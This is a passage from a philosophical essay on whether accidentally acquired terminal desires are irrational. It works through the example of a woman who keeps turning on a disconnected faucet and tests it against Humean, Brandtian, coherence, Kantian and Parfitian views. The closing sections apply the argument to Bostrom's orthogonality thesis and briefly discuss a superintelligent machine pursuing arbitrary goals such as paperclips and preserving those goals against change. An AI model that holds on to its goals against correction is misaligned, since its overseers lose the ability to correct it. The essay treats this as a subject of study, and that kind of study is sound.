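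He also cited experiments on animals. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when full. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. In another study, an experimenter twice put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements.

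These experiments show that behavior can outlast the need that produced it, but not that the rats wanted to scratch for the sake of scratching. The human examples are closer to terminal desires, though Allport offers them as common sense, not as cases he had studied. The banker might miss being young, or having few responsibilities, in which case another desire supports his longing for the sea. Still, it is hard to believe that every such longing has a hidden purpose.

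Allport thought that phobias and nervous tics also become independent of their origins. If the same process can produce both a phobia and a workman's pride in his work, then we can't tell whether a motive is a good one to have from the fact that it has outlived its purpose.

### Four explanations of the same behavior

Suppose the water company permanently disconnects the woman's building. She goes on turning on the faucets, although nothing comes out. There are at least four possible explanations:

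1. She still half believes that water will come out.
2. She knows that no water will come out, but still wants to turn on the faucet in order to get a drink.
3. She wants to turn on faucets for its own sake, without believing that this is worth doing.
4. She wants to turn on faucets for its own sake and also believes, falsely, that this is worth doing.

If she half expects water despite clear evidence that there won't be any, nearly everyone will agree that she is making a mistake. The mistake is in her belief, and her desire is mistaken only in the derivative sense that Hume allowed. But this has no bearing on terminal desires, because she wants to turn on the faucet only as a means to getting water. She may not even be irrational, since it makes sense to try the faucet now and then if she thinks there is a small chance that the company has reconnected the building.

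It is harder to imagine her wanting to turn on the faucet to get a drink while knowing that she won't get one. People seem to do something similar in a power cut when they flip the light switch as they enter a room. Perhaps they have forgotten for a moment that the power is off, or are acting out of habit. If someone were clearly aware that the power was off and still wanted to flip the switch to get light, her attitudes would be incoherent. She would violate a pattern that Cox (2020) describes in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, in which a fully rational person who wants something merely as a means stops wanting it when she stops believing that it is one.

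A Humean can accept this principle, since it doesn't evaluate anyone's ends. It is less controversial than the principle that people should want whatever they believe is a necessary means to their ends, which Smith and Harcourt disagree about in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004). Michael Smith thinks that people who violate the second principle are incoherent. Edward Harcourt replies that I can want something and know that it has a certain property without wanting the property. Even if Harcourt is right, his reply doesn't excuse the woman, who wants a means that she knows won't work.

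Someone who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake, and has no opinion about whether it is worthwhile, isn't making a mistake about anything. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes a similar case involving an aversion. Someone gets a painful headache whenever he eats ice cream, and comes to dislike the thought of eating it. Later he learns how to avoid the headaches, but the aversion remains, even though he doesn't believe that ice cream will hurt him. We could tell him that he is missing out on something he used to enjoy, but that is a criticism of the aversion's effects.

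Hubin thinks that the woman's desire, like any terminal desire, gives her a reason to act on it. Since the desire doesn't rest on a false belief, a rationalist who disagrees has to say that it is irrational because it is pointless. However, she may not have much of a desire at all. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Mill similarly thought that we can keep doing from habit what we no longer want for itself. If the woman reaches for the faucet without any interest in it, and wouldn't mind if someone stopped her, she may have only a habit that has outlived its purpose.

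Finally, suppose she believes that turning on faucets is worthwhile. A rationalist can say that this belief is false, but the desire may not depend on it. She may have noticed how much she wants to turn on faucets and concluded that there must be something good about it. Mill would presumably warn her against inferring that turning on faucets is good merely because she is used to doing it, since he says that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". He also says that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it, which might seem to encourage her inference.

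It is also unclear that her belief is false. If she believes only that she has some reason to turn on faucets, Hubin must agree with her, because he thinks that her desire to do so gives her one. On his view, she would be wrong only if she believed something stronger, such as that everyone is rationally required to want to turn on faucets. Even if her belief is false, she may have had good grounds for it, perhaps because everyone she trusted as a child told her it was true. In that case it would be natural to call her mistaken but not irrational.

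### How to tell them apart

We could try to find out which explanation is correct by changing one thing at a time. We could show her the severed pipe, give her plenty to drink, or persuade her that turning on faucets is pointless apart from the water. This is what we should expect to happen to her desire:

| Her state of mind | After seeing the severed pipe | After having plenty to drink | After being persuaded that it is pointless in itself |
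|---|---|---|---|
| Half expects water | It goes | It goes | No change |
| Wants a drink, but knows that no water will come | No change | It goes | No change |
| Wants to turn on faucets for its own sake, with no belief in its worth | No change | No change | No change |
| Wants to turn on faucets for its own sake and thinks it worthwhile | No change | No change | It goes, if it depends on the belief |

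The results could mislead us, because a terminal desire can depend causally on a belief. Someone might want a piece of fruit for its own sake but lose interest after learning that it tasted bad. Seeing the severed pipe might similarly end the woman's desire to turn on the faucet, even if she had wanted to turn it on for its own sake. We should therefore also ask what would satisfy her. A bottle of water will do just as well if she wants to turn on the faucet only as a means to a drink, but no substitute will do if she wants to turn it on for its own sake.

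But this question can be hard to answer too. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue that someone can want something without having a desire that every way of getting it would satisfy. A person who wants to drink milk may have no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. So when the woman says that she wants to turn on a faucet, she may mean one that works. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* distinguishes two versions of this. She may want to turn on a faucet and have water come out, in which case a dry faucet frustrates her desire. Or she may want to turn on a faucet on the condition that water comes out, in which case a dry faucet cancels her desire. In both versions bottled water won't satisfy her, so we could easily mistake her desire for a desire to turn on faucets for its own sake, whether or not they work.

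The case is more complicated if she believes that turning on faucets is worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that judging something good can lead a person to act without any prior desire. She might turn on faucets only because she thinks she ought to, as someone might keep up a family tradition he doesn't care about. If she stopped once we changed her mind, that wouldn't show that she had ever had a terminal desire to do it.

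### Whether the old desire survives

It might seem that we can't decide whether the woman's desire is mistaken until we know whether it is the desire she began with. She first wanted to turn on the faucet as a means, because she was thirsty. Whether she still has that desire depends on whether her belief about water was part of it or only its cause. If the belief was part of the desire, the desire ended when the belief did, and she now has a new one. If the belief was only a cause, the original desire may have survived.

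Michael Smith thinks that an instrumental desire is "nothing over and above" the terminal desire and the means-end belief that explain it, when they are suitably related. Sennett mentions a more extreme view, held by Stuart Rosenbaum, on which instrumental desires are just beliefs about how to satisfy other desires. Cox defends a view like Smith's but rejects one popular argument for it. Suppose that Jane wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise will help. The argument goes like this:

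1. Necessarily, if Jane has this desire and this belief and is fully rational, she wants to exercise.
2. The best explanation is that her wanting to exercise consists in her having the desire and the belief and being fully rational.

Cox replies that "fully rational" has two meanings. It might mean that Jane actually conforms to the principles of rationality. But then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her rational, just as paying your taxes is part of what makes you law-abiding, so her being rational can't also be part of what makes her want to exercise. If "fully rational" means only that she is disposed to conform to the principles, then the first premise is false, because a disposition can fail to operate even when nothing interferes with it.

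Cox thinks a better argument starts from how instrumental desires come and go. People usually stop wanting a means as soon as they lose the desire or belief behind it. Smith asks why this should happen if the desire and belief are merely part of the history of how the person came to want the means. Cox points out that they could sustain the instrumental desire without being part of it, as a switch keeps a light on without being part of the light. But if the dependence is only causal, we should expect it to fail sometimes, leaving "stray" instrumental desires that remain after the desires and beliefs that caused them have gone. Cox says that if there are any, nobody has observed them.

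Allport's banker looks like someone with a stray desire. He wanted to go to sea to earn a living, and he still wants to go though he no longer needs to. Cox could answer that the banker's longing is a new terminal desire that developed alongside the instrumental one while he was a sailor. This is plausible, and it fits Hubin's story too, since the woman became attached to faucets through repeated experience while she was still using them to get drinks. But if we call every desire that remains a new one, we will never observe a stray one. To use their absence as evidence, we need an independent way of recognizing them.

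Cox gives two other arguments that instrumental desires are made up of other desires and beliefs. The first is that a mind would then need fewer separate states. The second is that if Jane wants to be healthy, believes that exercise will help, and is rational, she is already disposed to exercise, so a separate desire to exercise would add nothing. Both arguments are reasonable, but Cox accepts that the question is empirical and that cognitive science is far from settling it directly.

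We can evaluate the woman without settling whether her desire is the old one or a new one. Suppose a man believes that a shop is closed because his neighbor said so, then learns that the neighbor was lying but still believes the shop is closed. We would criticize him for believing something without evidence, whether this was his old belief or a new one with the same content. If terminal desires needed support as beliefs do, we could criticize the woman in the same way. Humeans deny that any terminal desire, old or new, needs such support.

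A desire can have a bad history without being irrational, as Parfit said of desires that come from hypnosis or brain surgery. A rationalist might say that the old desire should have disappeared when its purpose did. That may be a fault in the process that produced her present desire, but if she now wants to turn on faucets for its own sake, we still have to ask what is wrong with wanting that.

### Brandt's list of faulty origins

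Brandt thought that some ways of acquiring a desire make it suspect. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes four of them:

1. The desire may depend on a false belief. Someone may want to become a stockbroker to please his parents, who actually care more about whether he is happy than whether he is rich.
2. It may come from advertising or the surrounding culture and not from experience. Someone may look down on a low-prestige job that he would enjoy if he tried it.
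3. It may be a generalization from untypical examples, as when a person who was once bitten by a dog avoids all dogs.
4. It may result from severe deprivation early in life. A child who grew up poor may become an adult who can't stop accumulating money.

Brandt hoped that people could weaken such desires through cognitive psychotherapy, his process of repeatedly and vividly reminding oneself of the facts. Part of this is learning to distinguish the thing one wants from the things one has come to associate with it. But Piper doubts that thinking about where a desire came from will always get rid of it. A rich man who remembers his poor childhood may congratulate himself on how far he has come, and want money all the more. Allport likewise thought that showing patients the origins of their phobias and tics usually doesn't cure them. This gives us some reason to doubt that a desire will fade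 just because its owner understands its history, though it isn't decisive against Brandt, whose process involves more than learning about origins.

The woman's desire doesn't fit easily anywhere on the list. Faucets really did give her water, she learned this from experience and not from advertising, and the faucets she used were typical. We also have no reason to think she went thirsty as a child. To criticize her, Brandt has to say that she fails to discriminate between turning on a faucet and getting a drink.

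An example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* shows what is wrong with this. A man came to associate condensed milk with being cared for when he was an infant. As an adult, he has an overwhelming craving for it and neglects his friends. Piper says that Brandt would call the craving irrational because it rests on the mistaken assumption that condensed milk is the only way to get the care he needs. But the man may know that friends would comfort him more than milk does. Conditioning can explain his craving without a false belief, and it can explain the woman's desire in the same way.

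If we attributed such beliefs to everyone with a conditioned desire, we would also have to criticize people for loving Christmas carols. Brandt tried to avoid this by counting only the desires that his process would weaken, but a person's love of carols might fade more easily than his craving for milk.

Piper suggests that Brandt has really distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. This seems right about the milk example. The craving is worrying because it keeps the man from his friends, while loving carols does no harm. If the woman's desire kept her from her friends, we could criticize it on the same grounds, but Humeans already accept this kind of criticism.

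### Whether wanting something involves thinking it good

So far we have assumed that the woman can want to turn on faucets for its own sake without believing that it is worthwhile. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. If they are right, every terminal desire includes an evaluation that could be false.

In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer discusses two versions of this view. On one, wanting to do something is the same as believing it would be good. On the other, which Alex Gregory defends, it is the same as believing one has a reason to do it. If Gregory is right, the woman can't want to turn on faucets without believing she has a reason to. If she also believed she had no reason to, she would be contradicting herself.

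Gregory's view doesn't by itself refute Humeans, because they can still say that the woman's belief about her reasons is true. If we combined his view with Hubin's, the belief would make itself true, because believing that she had a reason would be the same as having the desire, and having the desire would give her the reason. To show that her belief is false, a rationalist also needs to show that merely wanting to turn on faucets doesn't give her a reason to do it.

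Archer argues that desires don't always match beliefs about reasons. In Archer's example, Sam is a psychopath who enjoys torturing animals. A philosophy course completely convinces him that he has a reason to stop, but he still has no desire to. Gregory replies to less extreme cases. Someone who needs to see the dentist but says she doesn't want to go may mean only that she doesn't want the pain, and a depressed person may want to do something without being motivated to do it. Archer answers that neither reply gives us grounds for thinking that Sam secretly wants to stop. But even if Archer is right about Sam, the example shows only that a person can believe he has a reason without having the corresponding desire. It doesn't show that the woman who wants to turn on faucets can want this without believing that she has a reason to.

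Archer's other objection does apply to her view. Suppose you resent a coworker's success and are briefly tempted to sabotage her project. The idea horrifies you, and you believe you have no reason at all to do it. If wanting to do it were the same as believing you have a reason to, you would have contradictory beliefs and so be irrational. But Archer thinks being tempted isn't irrational as long as you don't give in. The same objection applies if wanting something is believing it good.

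This is convincing about passing temptations, but less so as a defense of the woman, because a rationalist may think it is irrational to have a settled desire for something one believes to be worthless. We can't assume that the rationalist is wrong about this in order to show that her desire involves no evaluative belief. But Archer's example does raise a problem for the view that desires involve evaluative beliefs, since that view implies that everyone who feels a temptation like this has contradictory beliefs.

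Archer prefers a more modest view, on which a desire involves an appearance, not a belief, that something is good or that there is a reason to do it. A straight stick looks bent when partly under water, even to people who know it is straight. Similarly, turning on a faucet might seem worthwhile to the woman even though she knows it isn't. If so, her desire does represent something, and may represent it wrongly, which is enough to reject the first premise of Hume's argument. But seeing the stick as bent doesn't make people irrational, so it wouldn't follow that she is irrational because turning on faucets seems good to her.

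Mill also thought that desiring something involves seeing it in a favorable light. He held that thinking of something as desirable, apart from its consequences, is the same as thinking of it as pleasant. The woman might think of turning on faucets as pleasant without having any view about whether it is worthwhile. If she expects to enjoy it and doesn't, she can learn from experience that she was wrong, as a miser can learn that more money won't make him happier. But if she does enjoy it, she is right to think of it as pleasant, even if the faucet is dry.

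A critic who says her desire rests on a false belief therefore has to find out what she believes about turning on faucets, not infer it from her desire. Suppose he finds that she thinks turning them on is worthwhile, and persuades her that it isn't. If she still wants to do it, he can no longer say that her desire rests on that belief. He then has to argue that it is irrational to want something for its own sake while believing that it is worthless.

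## What each view predicts about a reflective agent with accidental values

Suppose the critic succeeds in showing that it is irrational to want to turn on faucets for its own sake. It still doesn't follow that the woman would stop wanting to if she thought about it for long enough. To get from a verdict about her desire to a prediction about her, we need two further premises, which appear here as steps 2 and 3:

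1. The desire is irrational.
2. Detection: if she reflected well, she would discover what is wrong with it.
3. Change: if she discovered what is wrong with it, she would lose it.
4. So if she reflected well, she would lose the desire.

The change premise fails for many people who are afraid of flying. They know the accident figures and agree that their fear is unreasonable, but they are still afraid. Hubin imagines a similar failure in someone who knows that an action would get her something she wants with no drawbacks. Because of an oddity in her brain, she doesn't want to take the action even after thinking about this repeatedly and vividly. If Parfit is right, the detection premise fails for the man who doesn't care what he feels on future Tuesdays, since he knows all the facts and sees nothing wrong with his preference.

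A Humean who finds no fault in accidental values doesn't have to predict that a reflective agent will keep them, because people also lose desires that had nothing wrong with them.

We could make both premises true by definition, by calling people reflective only if they find and correct every fault in what they want. But then we couldn't predict anything about an actual person until we knew whether she was reflective in this sense, which is much like Parfit's complaint about defining "thinking clearly". It is more useful to ask about an agent who reflects well in the procedural sense. The main views then predict different things about the woman:

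| View | Would she detect a fault? | Would detecting it change the desire? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humean | The desire has no fault in itself, though she may notice its costs | Only with the help of another desire | She keeps it unless her other desires outweigh it |
| Full-information | She needn't notice one, since a faulty desire is one that would fade | Yes, by definition | Neither, until we know how her mind would respond to the facts |
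| Coherence | Yes, if the desire fits badly with the rest | It tends to, if she is disposed towards coherence | Loss, unless she finds a way to make the desire fit |
| Kantian | Only if the desire conflicts with valuing rational choice | Yes, insofar as she is rational | Neither, because her desire is harmless |
| Parfitian | Only if she starts with roughly the right views about what is worth wanting | Only if she responds to reasons as she should | Neither |

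### Costs and present desires

On the Humean view, what happens to the woman's desire depends on what else she wants. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) defends the psychological side of this view, that reasoning can change a desire only with the help of another desire. Opponents such as Stephen Darwall have described people who seem to acquire a new motive by reasoning alone, and Sinhababu argues that Humeans can explain these cases more simply. But he claims only that his theory is true of human beings, and he thinks agents with a different psychology are possible, so it doesn't predict what every reflective agent would do.

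We can make the Humean prediction more exact with some invented numbers. Suppose that the woman's desire to turn on faucets has a weight of 1, and that keeping it sets back her other desires by c, because it takes up time and sometimes makes her miss her bus. Suppose also that she could get rid of the desire without any effort, and would then stop turning on faucets. Measured by her present desires, keeping it has a value of 1 − c and dropping it has a value of 0. So she keeps the desire if c is below 1 and drops it if c is above 1.

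The agent decides based on what she wants now, and she now wants to turn on faucets. If she dropped the desire, she would stop turning them on, which is a loss by her present standards even though she wouldn't miss the desire once it was gone. Learning that the desire came from conditioning doesn't change this unless it reveals a drawback she hadn't noticed or she has a further desire about where her desires come from.

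### Shemmer's argument that desires support themselves

This calculation treats the woman's desire as a consideration in favor of keeping that same desire. Shemmer argues that Humeans have to accept something like this. He defends the claim that a desire can't give someone a reason to act unless there is also a reason to keep the desire:

1. Suppose that a desire gives you a reason to do something, but there is no reason to keep the desire. Suppose also that nothing else counts for or against the action, or for getting rid of the desire.
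2. Then it would not be irrational to will the desire away, if you could.
3. If you did, your reason to act would disappear too.
4. So you could rationally will away a reason that you knew you had. But reasons are just the kind of thing that it is irrational to will away, other things being equal.
5. So if a desire gives you a reason to act, there must be a reason to keep it.

Jonathan Dancy and Parfit accept this conclusion and use it against the Humean view. They think that no desire can give us a reason to keep it, and infer that desires don't give us reasons to act either. Shemmer instead argues that if some desires do give us reasons to act, and nothing independent of those desires supports them, then the desires themselves must give us reasons to keep them.

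Parfit objects that, on the Humean view, a fully informed desire for future pain would give us a reason to go on wanting pain, which he thinks is clearly false. Shemmer replies that for most of us such a desire would give no reasons at all. On his version of the view, a terminal desire gives a person reasons only if it is fully informed and she endorses it. Following Michael Bratman, he holds that she endorses a desire when she has a policy of treating it as a reason, is prepared to act on that policy, and has no conflicting policy. Most people have a policy of disregarding passing desires that will hurt them later. Someone without such a policy might have a reason to keep a desire for pain, but Shemmer thinks our intuitions are a poor guide to a person so unlike us.

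On Shemmer's view, endorsement also matters in the woman's case. If she has never decided to treat her desire as a reason, or has a policy of ignoring urges she can't see the point of, the desire gives her no reason to turn on faucets or to keep wanting to. Hubin would still say the desire gives her a reason as long as she has it.

Shemmer also distinguishes reasons to keep a desire from reasons to acquire it. If the woman endorses her desire, she has a reason to keep it, but her neighbor, who has never wanted to turn on faucets for its own sake, has no reason to start. If the woman woke up without the desire, she would have no reason to try to get it back. So two people who were alike except for this conditioning could each have a reason to stay as they are.

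One objection is that this makes accidental values too secure, because a person could pick up many desires by accident and then have reasons to keep them all. Shemmer answers that whether she endorses one desire depends partly on which others she has already endorsed. She might endorse her desire for sweet things despite worrying about her health, but she is less likely to if she has already endorsed several other unhealthy desires.

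The weakest part of the argument is step 4, which claims that it is irrational to will away a reason. Suppose I have promised to help you move house, and you offer to release me from the promise. I have a reason to help you, but I don't seem irrational if I accept your offer and lose the reason. Perhaps some desires are like this, and give us a reason only to avoid having the desire while ignoring it. We could then comply either by acting on the desire or by getting rid of it. Shemmer replies that such a desire would not give us a reason to act, and that most contemporary subjectivists think some desires do. This is a fair reply to those subjectivists, but a Humean could say that casual desires are like the promise and deeper ones are not. If so, the woman might have no reason to keep or lose her desire, whereas a parent would have a strong reason to go on caring about his child.

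### Wanting to care only about what is worthwhile

So far the woman has had no opinion about whether turning on faucets is worth doing. Now suppose she has concluded that it isn't, and that she also has a desire, of weight w, to care only about what is worthwhile. If she drops the desire to turn on faucets, she satisfies this second desire, so dropping it is now worth w instead of 0. Keeping it is still worth 1 − c. She therefore drops it if w + c is greater than 1. For example:

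| Cost of keeping it (c) | Desire to care only about what is worthwhile (w) | Keeping it (1 − c) | Dropping it (w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | She keeps it |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | She drops it |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | She drops it |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | She keeps it |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | She drops it |

In the last row, the woman gives up a desire that doesn't interfere with anything else she wants to do. She thinks about the desire, judges it pointless and loses it, as a rationalist would expect a rational person to do. But a Humean can explain this without calling the desire irrational, by saying that she wanted something else more. So even if we found that reflective people usually gave up their pointless desires, that wouldn't show which view was right.

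A Humean might ask why the woman shouldn't get rid of the second desire instead. She may have picked it up by accident too, perhaps from parents who disapproved of idleness. But judged by her present desires, she would gain nothing from this, because she would still care about something worthless, which she now wants to avoid.

Rationalists may reply that every rational agent must have the second desire. In a similar dispute about moral motivation, Dreier proposed that a second-order desire (a desire about one's own desires) explains why people who change their moral views usually change their motives too. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* argues that rationality requires the desire Dreier relies on, because it makes a person's desires more unified and coherent. If the same were true of the desire to care only about what is worthwhile, then w would be above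 0 for every rational agent. But that wouldn't settle whether the woman would give up her desire to turn on faucets. If keeping it had no downside for her, she would give it up only if w were above 1, and a requirement to have the second desire doesn't determine how strong it must be.

The woman may also be wrong about these weights. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that people often misjudge how much they care about something, partly because of temptation, fear, anger and social pressure. If a friend laughs at her for turning on faucets, she may feel for an hour that nothing matters to her more than being sensible. More time to think may not help, since she would start from the wrong idea of what is important to her.

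Shemmer suggests that people can guard against such distortions by protecting some of their policies the way a constitution is protected. If a change to a constitution needs two thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for the change counts for only three quarters as much. His example is a young driver who decides before a trip to give great weight to his future safety, whatever his friends say in the car. The woman could use the same method to protect a policy of caring only about what is worthwhile. Suppose that c is 0 and w is 0.8, so that she would ordinarily keep her desire to turn on faucets. If she counts desires that conflict with the policy at three quarters of their weight, that desire counts for only 0.75 and she drops it. But she could equally protect the desire against passing moods of embarrassment, so a Humean can't predict what she will do from the weights of her desires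 alone.

### Wanting a thing and wanting one's desires satisfied

Some people will think that the woman should drop her desire even if it burdens her only slightly, because she could be just as content without it. This would be right if all she wanted was to have no unsatisfied desires, since dropping a desire achieves that as well as satisfying it does. If she wanted to have as many satisfied desires as possible, she should replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, such as a desire for the sun to rise.

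But wanting to turn on faucets is different from wanting one's desires satisfied, whatever they are. Suppose a doctor offers a mother a pill that will make her stop caring about her sick child and care just as much about the sun rising. If she took it, she would get what she wanted every morning. She will refuse, because she wants her child to get well, and the pill does nothing for the child. The woman's desire is much less important, but it has the same structure, since she wants to turn on faucets, not to be free of frustration.

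Most people want both particular things and general contentment. This may be why it seems obvious that the woman could give up her desire. We may be imagining that she cares mostly about being content and only a little about faucets.

### Facts, coherence and rational choice

Brandt's view gives us both premises at once, because he defines an irrational desire as one that would not survive cognitive psychotherapy. The woman doesn't have to detect a fault in her desire, as long as it fades. But this means we can't use the desire's irrationality to predict that she will lose it, since we have to know whether it would survive cognitive psychotherapy before we can call it irrational.

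Sinhababu's account of desire gives some reason to expect the woman's desire to survive. Following Hume, he argues that the immediate effect of vividly imagining something we want is to make us want it more. Vivid images can also turn someone against something, but they do so by strengthening her aversions or giving her new beliefs. Someone who wants to marry may lose interest after picturing an unhappy marriage, because she strongly dislikes the thought of constant quarrels. The woman already knows what turning on a faucet is like, and we have no reason to think she dislikes anything about it. If she pictures it vividly and often, she may come to want it even more.

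Michael Smith's coherence view comes closer to supplying both premises. A woman who examined her desires could notice that this one fits with none of the others, and Smith thinks that beliefs about what we would rationally want tend to change what we do want. But Hills (2008) argues against Smith in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that rational deliberation needn't include making one's desires systematically justifiable. If Hills is right, the woman could deliberate rationally without looking for a principle that connects her desires.

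Even if she did look for one, she could make her desires more coherent by adding to them. She might come to like small mechanical actions of every kind, such as flipping switches, closing latches and turning keys. Her desire to turn on faucets would then be an instance of a more general desire. Smith can reply that dropping one desire is simpler than acquiring several, but he requires that her desires be unified, and she could meet that requirement either way.

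In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem* about how to criticize terminal desires was wrong, and that the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising one. His argument about agony already took a similar approach, and the terminal desires it required were supposed to take priority over a person's other desires, not replace them. If this approach is right, the woman could have all the required desires and still want to turn on faucets, as long as this never interfered with anyone's ability to reason and act.

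The Kantian view has similar implications. Someone with an accidental desire to destroy people's capacity to choose could discover by reflecting that this desire conflicts with his commitment to rational choice. Korsgaard's claim that rational people are moved by the requirements they recognize supplies the change premise, but only for people who are rational in that respect. The woman would find no such conflict, because her desire doesn't threaten anyone's capacity to choose.

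### Parfit and the right place to start

A Parfitian can condemn a desire without predicting what its owner would do. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, accepts Parfit's view that there are truths about what is worth wanting, and describes an agent with a "fitting psychology", who wants for its own sake whatever is desirable for its own sake. But he thinks nothing guarantees that people will end up with fitting psychologies, and that there is no neutral way to test whether they have. They can only resolve conflicts in their thinking in the way that seems most plausible to them, and hope that they started in roughly the right place.

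This helps explain why learning that a value is accidental doesn't count as detecting a fault in it. Parfit conceded that if evolution produced most of our beliefs about what matters, this would count strongly against the view that we can recognize their truth. Chappell replies that if evolution didn't produce them, some other natural process did, and that this would be no more or less suspicious. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) adds that by trying to refute the evolutionary explanation, Parfit left his view "hostage to empirical fortune". Chappell's point applies to training as well as evolution. A woman whose parents taught her to care about strangers also acquired that concern by accident. Suppose she learns this and decides to keep caring about strangers but stop caring about faucets. Since the two desires have similar histories, she must be relying on her opinion of strangers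 and faucets.

Chappell grants that people with good judgment are lucky in one sense, since they could easily have had worse teachers. But he distinguishes being lucky to have acquired good judgment from being lucky each time they judge correctly. This distinction defends someone whose values are already good, but it doesn't help someone who started with bad values and might feel just as confident.

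Parfit was more optimistic about detection. He thought that people who believe, as he did, that we can recognize truths about what matters must defend the claim that we and others would not deeply disagree under ideal conditions. If this convergence claim is true, most people who reflected well would come to see which of their ends weren't worth having. But Parfit also allowed that there could be people who reasoned perfectly and still had radically different values, so his claim supports predictions about actual people, not about every possible agent.

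### Whether better reasoning finds better ends

In an online exchange about the orthogonality thesis, a blogger who believes in objective moral truths argued that a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not. It would then pursue pleasure, just as Parfit's man, if he were fully rational, would start to care about his pain on Tuesdays. The blogger was not certain, though, and gave the orthogonality thesis about a 50 percent chance of being true.

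The blogger defends the detection premise by arguing that intelligence is general. A machine able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics and know which things are possible, so it would be surprising if it couldn't also discover truths about value. Evolution shaped human beings to reproduce, but they still worked out that it is irrational not to care what happens to them on future Tuesdays.

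Chappell replied in the comments that this conflates two kinds of rationality. Intelligence corresponds roughly to procedural rationality, while responding correctly to reasons is closer to wisdom. He compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider web with many clusters, each a fully coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning makes a person's beliefs more coherent and so moves her along the strands towards one of the clusters. But nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others, and from most starting points she would never reach it. He thought greater intelligence may be necessary for insight into what matters, but doubted that it is sufficient, since plenty of clever philosophers hold misguided views.

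The blogger answered that reasoning makes our existing beliefs coherent and also lets us grasp new truths, so someone who at first saw nothing wrong with ignoring Tuesdays could come to see by reflecting that it's a mistake. Changing one's mind often does feel like grasping a new truth. But a person who reflected her way into a false view could have the same feeling, so the feeling isn't good evidence that she has found the truth.

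The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. A machine that made mistakes in calculus would soon fail at practical tasks, such as putting a satellite into the right orbit, which would give it a reason to check its work. But a machine that wrongly believed paperclips were worth making could succeed at everything it tried, so nothing that happened to it would reveal the mistake.

The blogger also needs the change premise. The blogger answers the objection that many intelligent people don't care about others by saying that most human beings suffer from akrasia, or acting against their own judgment, and that a fully rational machine would not. But a machine might accept that paperclips are worthless yet have no desire to care only about what is worthwhile, like the woman when w is 0. To say that such a machine would not be fully rational is to assume that rationality guarantees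 a strong enough desire of this kind, which Humeans deny.

Chappell's reply leaves the blogger one way to defend the detection premise. He said that whether good reasoning is enough to discover what is possible depends on whether false views about it are ultimately incoherent, and that false moral views don't seem to be. Smith and the Kantians think some false moral views are incoherent. If they are right, reasoning that only increased coherence would still lead an agent away from those mistakes, wherever it started. But their arguments apply at most to ends that conflict with rational agency, such as a desire to destroy people's capacity to choose. Even if those arguments succeeded, an agent could reason its way to complete coherence and still want to turn on faucets.

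## What follows for the orthogonality thesis

If an agent could reason its way to complete coherence and still want to turn on faucets, a far more intelligent agent might also have a pointless goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an artificial mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

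Bostrom warned against assuming that an intelligent machine would want roughly what people want. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these for their own sake.

### Why Parfit's man is not a counterexample

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions, but none of them rules out a goal for being pointless or cruel. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. An agent may also need some intelligence to have a goal at all, since the goal has to guide its decisions. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

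Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which is close to procedural rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. He cites Parfit's claim that the man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, but takes no stand on it. The man could be excellent at predicting and planning, and so very intelligent, even if he doesn't respond to a reason that a fully rational agent would.

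This definition suits Bostrom's purpose of working out what powerful systems would do. A rationalist might call a machine irrational for wanting only paperclips, and a Humean would disagree, but both could expect it to make paperclips.

However, Parfit's man is an awkward example. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that Bostrom also thinks intelligent agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. But the man's concerns change every Tuesday. Street imagines one such person, Hortense, who hires thugs to drag her Tuesday self to a painful operation. Petersen concludes that Hortense is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own standards.

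This seems too quick, because hiring the thugs may be a good way for Hortense to get what she wants now, given a change in herself that she can foresee but can't prevent. In any case, Bostrom could use a different example. Podgorski's Garfield, who always minds pain on Mondays more than on other days, has preferences as strange as Hortense's, but his preferences at different times never conflict.

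### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

The Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. This is different from the Humean view that no terminal desire is in itself irrational. Someone could think that every action requires a desire and still agree with Parfit that some desires are irrational.

The theory of motivation helps Bostrom answer an objection. A critic might say that any sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it certain motives. If beliefs can't motivate by themselves, the objection fails. But Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they can:

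1. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produce.
2. An agent might be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
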